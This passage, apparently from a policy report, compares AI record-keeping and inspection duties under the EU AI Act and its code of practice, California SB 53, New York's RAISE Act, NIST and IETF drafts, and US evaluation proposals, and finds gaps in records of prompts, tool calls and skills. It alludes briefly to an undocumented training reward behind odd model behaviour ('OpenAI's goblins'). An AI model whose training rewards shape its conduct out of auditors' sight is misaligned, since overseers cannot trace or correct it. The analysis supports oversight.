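Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation. It covers how they trained and tested the model, the test results, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used. For the most capable models, it also has to describe the evaluation methods in detail and, where applicable, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), fine-tuning and how the software components fit together. Providers have to keep the documentation current, but the Act doesn't require them to save old versions. A provider based outside the EU needs a representative there, who keeps a copy for 10 years after the model's release.

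The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance, goes further. Signatories keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for 10 years after its release. For their most capable models, they also send the Commission's AI Office a report that includes the system prompt and explains how the model's development differs from that of their other models. Anthropic cut this kind of information from the public version of its 2025 risk report. Signatories give each update to the AI Office report a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the report changed. The resulting history resembles a formation record, but it tracks changes to the report, which may lag well behind changes to the agent.

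The AI Office can demand further information, appoint independent experts and test a model itself. It also supervises most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model. If a company builds its agent on someone else's model, a national authority normally supervises the agent while the AI Office supervises the model. An authority that can't finish an investigation without information about the model can ask the AI Office for it, and the Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The agent's history would then be split between the two regulators, and the AI Office would decide how much of the model's history the national authority could read.

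### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and must publish any material change to it, with the reason, within 30 days. They must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The state's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of risks from models that companies use internally. The law does not provide for routine inspections.

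The law's most useful rule for an investigator requires a company that redacts trade secrets or other sensitive passages to describe what it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. This prevents the company from destroying the original before a court or the attorney general can ask for it. But the rule preserves only what the company wrote in the document, so a reward it never mentioned, like the one behind OpenAI's goblins, would be missing from the original too.

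The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a stronger rule on evidence. That version would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Developers would also have had to keep dated records of changes to their safety protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect in January 2027.

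### Drafts and principles that bind nobody

The US standards agency NIST, whose guidance is voluntary, published two relevant drafts in summer 2026. According to Zhao and colleagues, one of them, AI 300-1, provides templates for public documentation of datasets and models and leaves complete systems "to future work". It therefore has no defined place to document an approval step or the rules on which tool calls may run. In a comment to NIST, Zhao proposed documenting tool definitions together with the model version they belong to.

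AI 200-2, which covers evaluation, warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". Another comment to NIST proposed that evaluation records identify exactly what was tested. That would improve records for agents, since a score published under a model's name may depend heavily on the harness.

A September 2026 IETF draft covers how agents prove their identity and get permission to act. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields. One is the action the agent requested, but Zhao and colleagues found that the fields omit details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. The draft also calls for versioned access policies, so an auditor could look up which policy applied on a given day. Each operator writes its own policy, and the draft binds only software makers who choose to implement it.

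The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability and traceable identity. It notes that responsibility is divided among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, a division that also leaves agents' records scattered. The main report describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It may influence later standards, but it does not require anyone to keep logs.

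### The duties side by side

The table covers the laws and the code of practice. A dash means there is no specific requirement. The New York column gives the act as the legislature passed it, before the amendments.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the record | provider; also the deployer, for logs it controls | model provider | companies that sign | large frontier developers | large developers |
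| Prompts | — | — | system prompt, for the most capable models | — | — |
| Tool calls | only as "events", with no required fields | — | — | — | — |
| Skills | — | — | — | — | — |
| Training | data, methods, design choices | data, methods, design choices, computing power | the same, and differences from the company's other models | — | — |
| Tests | signed and dated reports | results | results | summaries of risk assessments | enough detail to repeat them |
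| Changes over time | relevant changes by the provider | current version only | old versions of documents; log of report updates | changes to the safety framework | dated changes to the safety protocol |
| Who may inspect | authorities and certifying bodies | AI Office; national authorities can request documents | AI Office | — | state officials, for the safety protocol |
| How long | documents 10 years from release; logs at least six months | 10 years, for a non-EU provider's representative | 10 years from release | five years, for the originals of redacted documents | while the model is in use, plus five years |

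The row for skills is empty. Prompts appear only in the code of practice, and tool calls only as unspecified events. The two state columns also have no entry for training, and California's has none for inspection. A company could comply with every rule in the table and still have no record of who wrote version 3 of a skill or why.

Every cell in the row for changes is filled, but most cover changes to documents and policies. Only the rules for high-risk systems require a description of changes to the system itself, and they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

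### Who would inspect in the United States

In autumn 2026, the American debate turned to compulsory outside evaluation. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

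Without licences, a company might find it easier to choose an evaluator who asks few questions. The government would need strong evidence to convince a court, and most of that evidence would be in training records and incident logs that the company holds. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. California's five-year rule for redacted documents may not survive, depending on the new wording.

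In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a tougher scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. Resident evaluators could read logs as agents and staff produce them, and would be much more likely to notice a gap than METR's researchers were in six days at OpenAI. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. That objection is stronger against resident evaluators, who would be expensive for a small lab, than against requiring a change log, which costs very little.

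Congress has not passed either proposal. Even if it does, a right to inspect would be much less useful without a duty to keep records, since an evaluator who arrives in 2027 can't read training outputs that a lab deleted in 2026.
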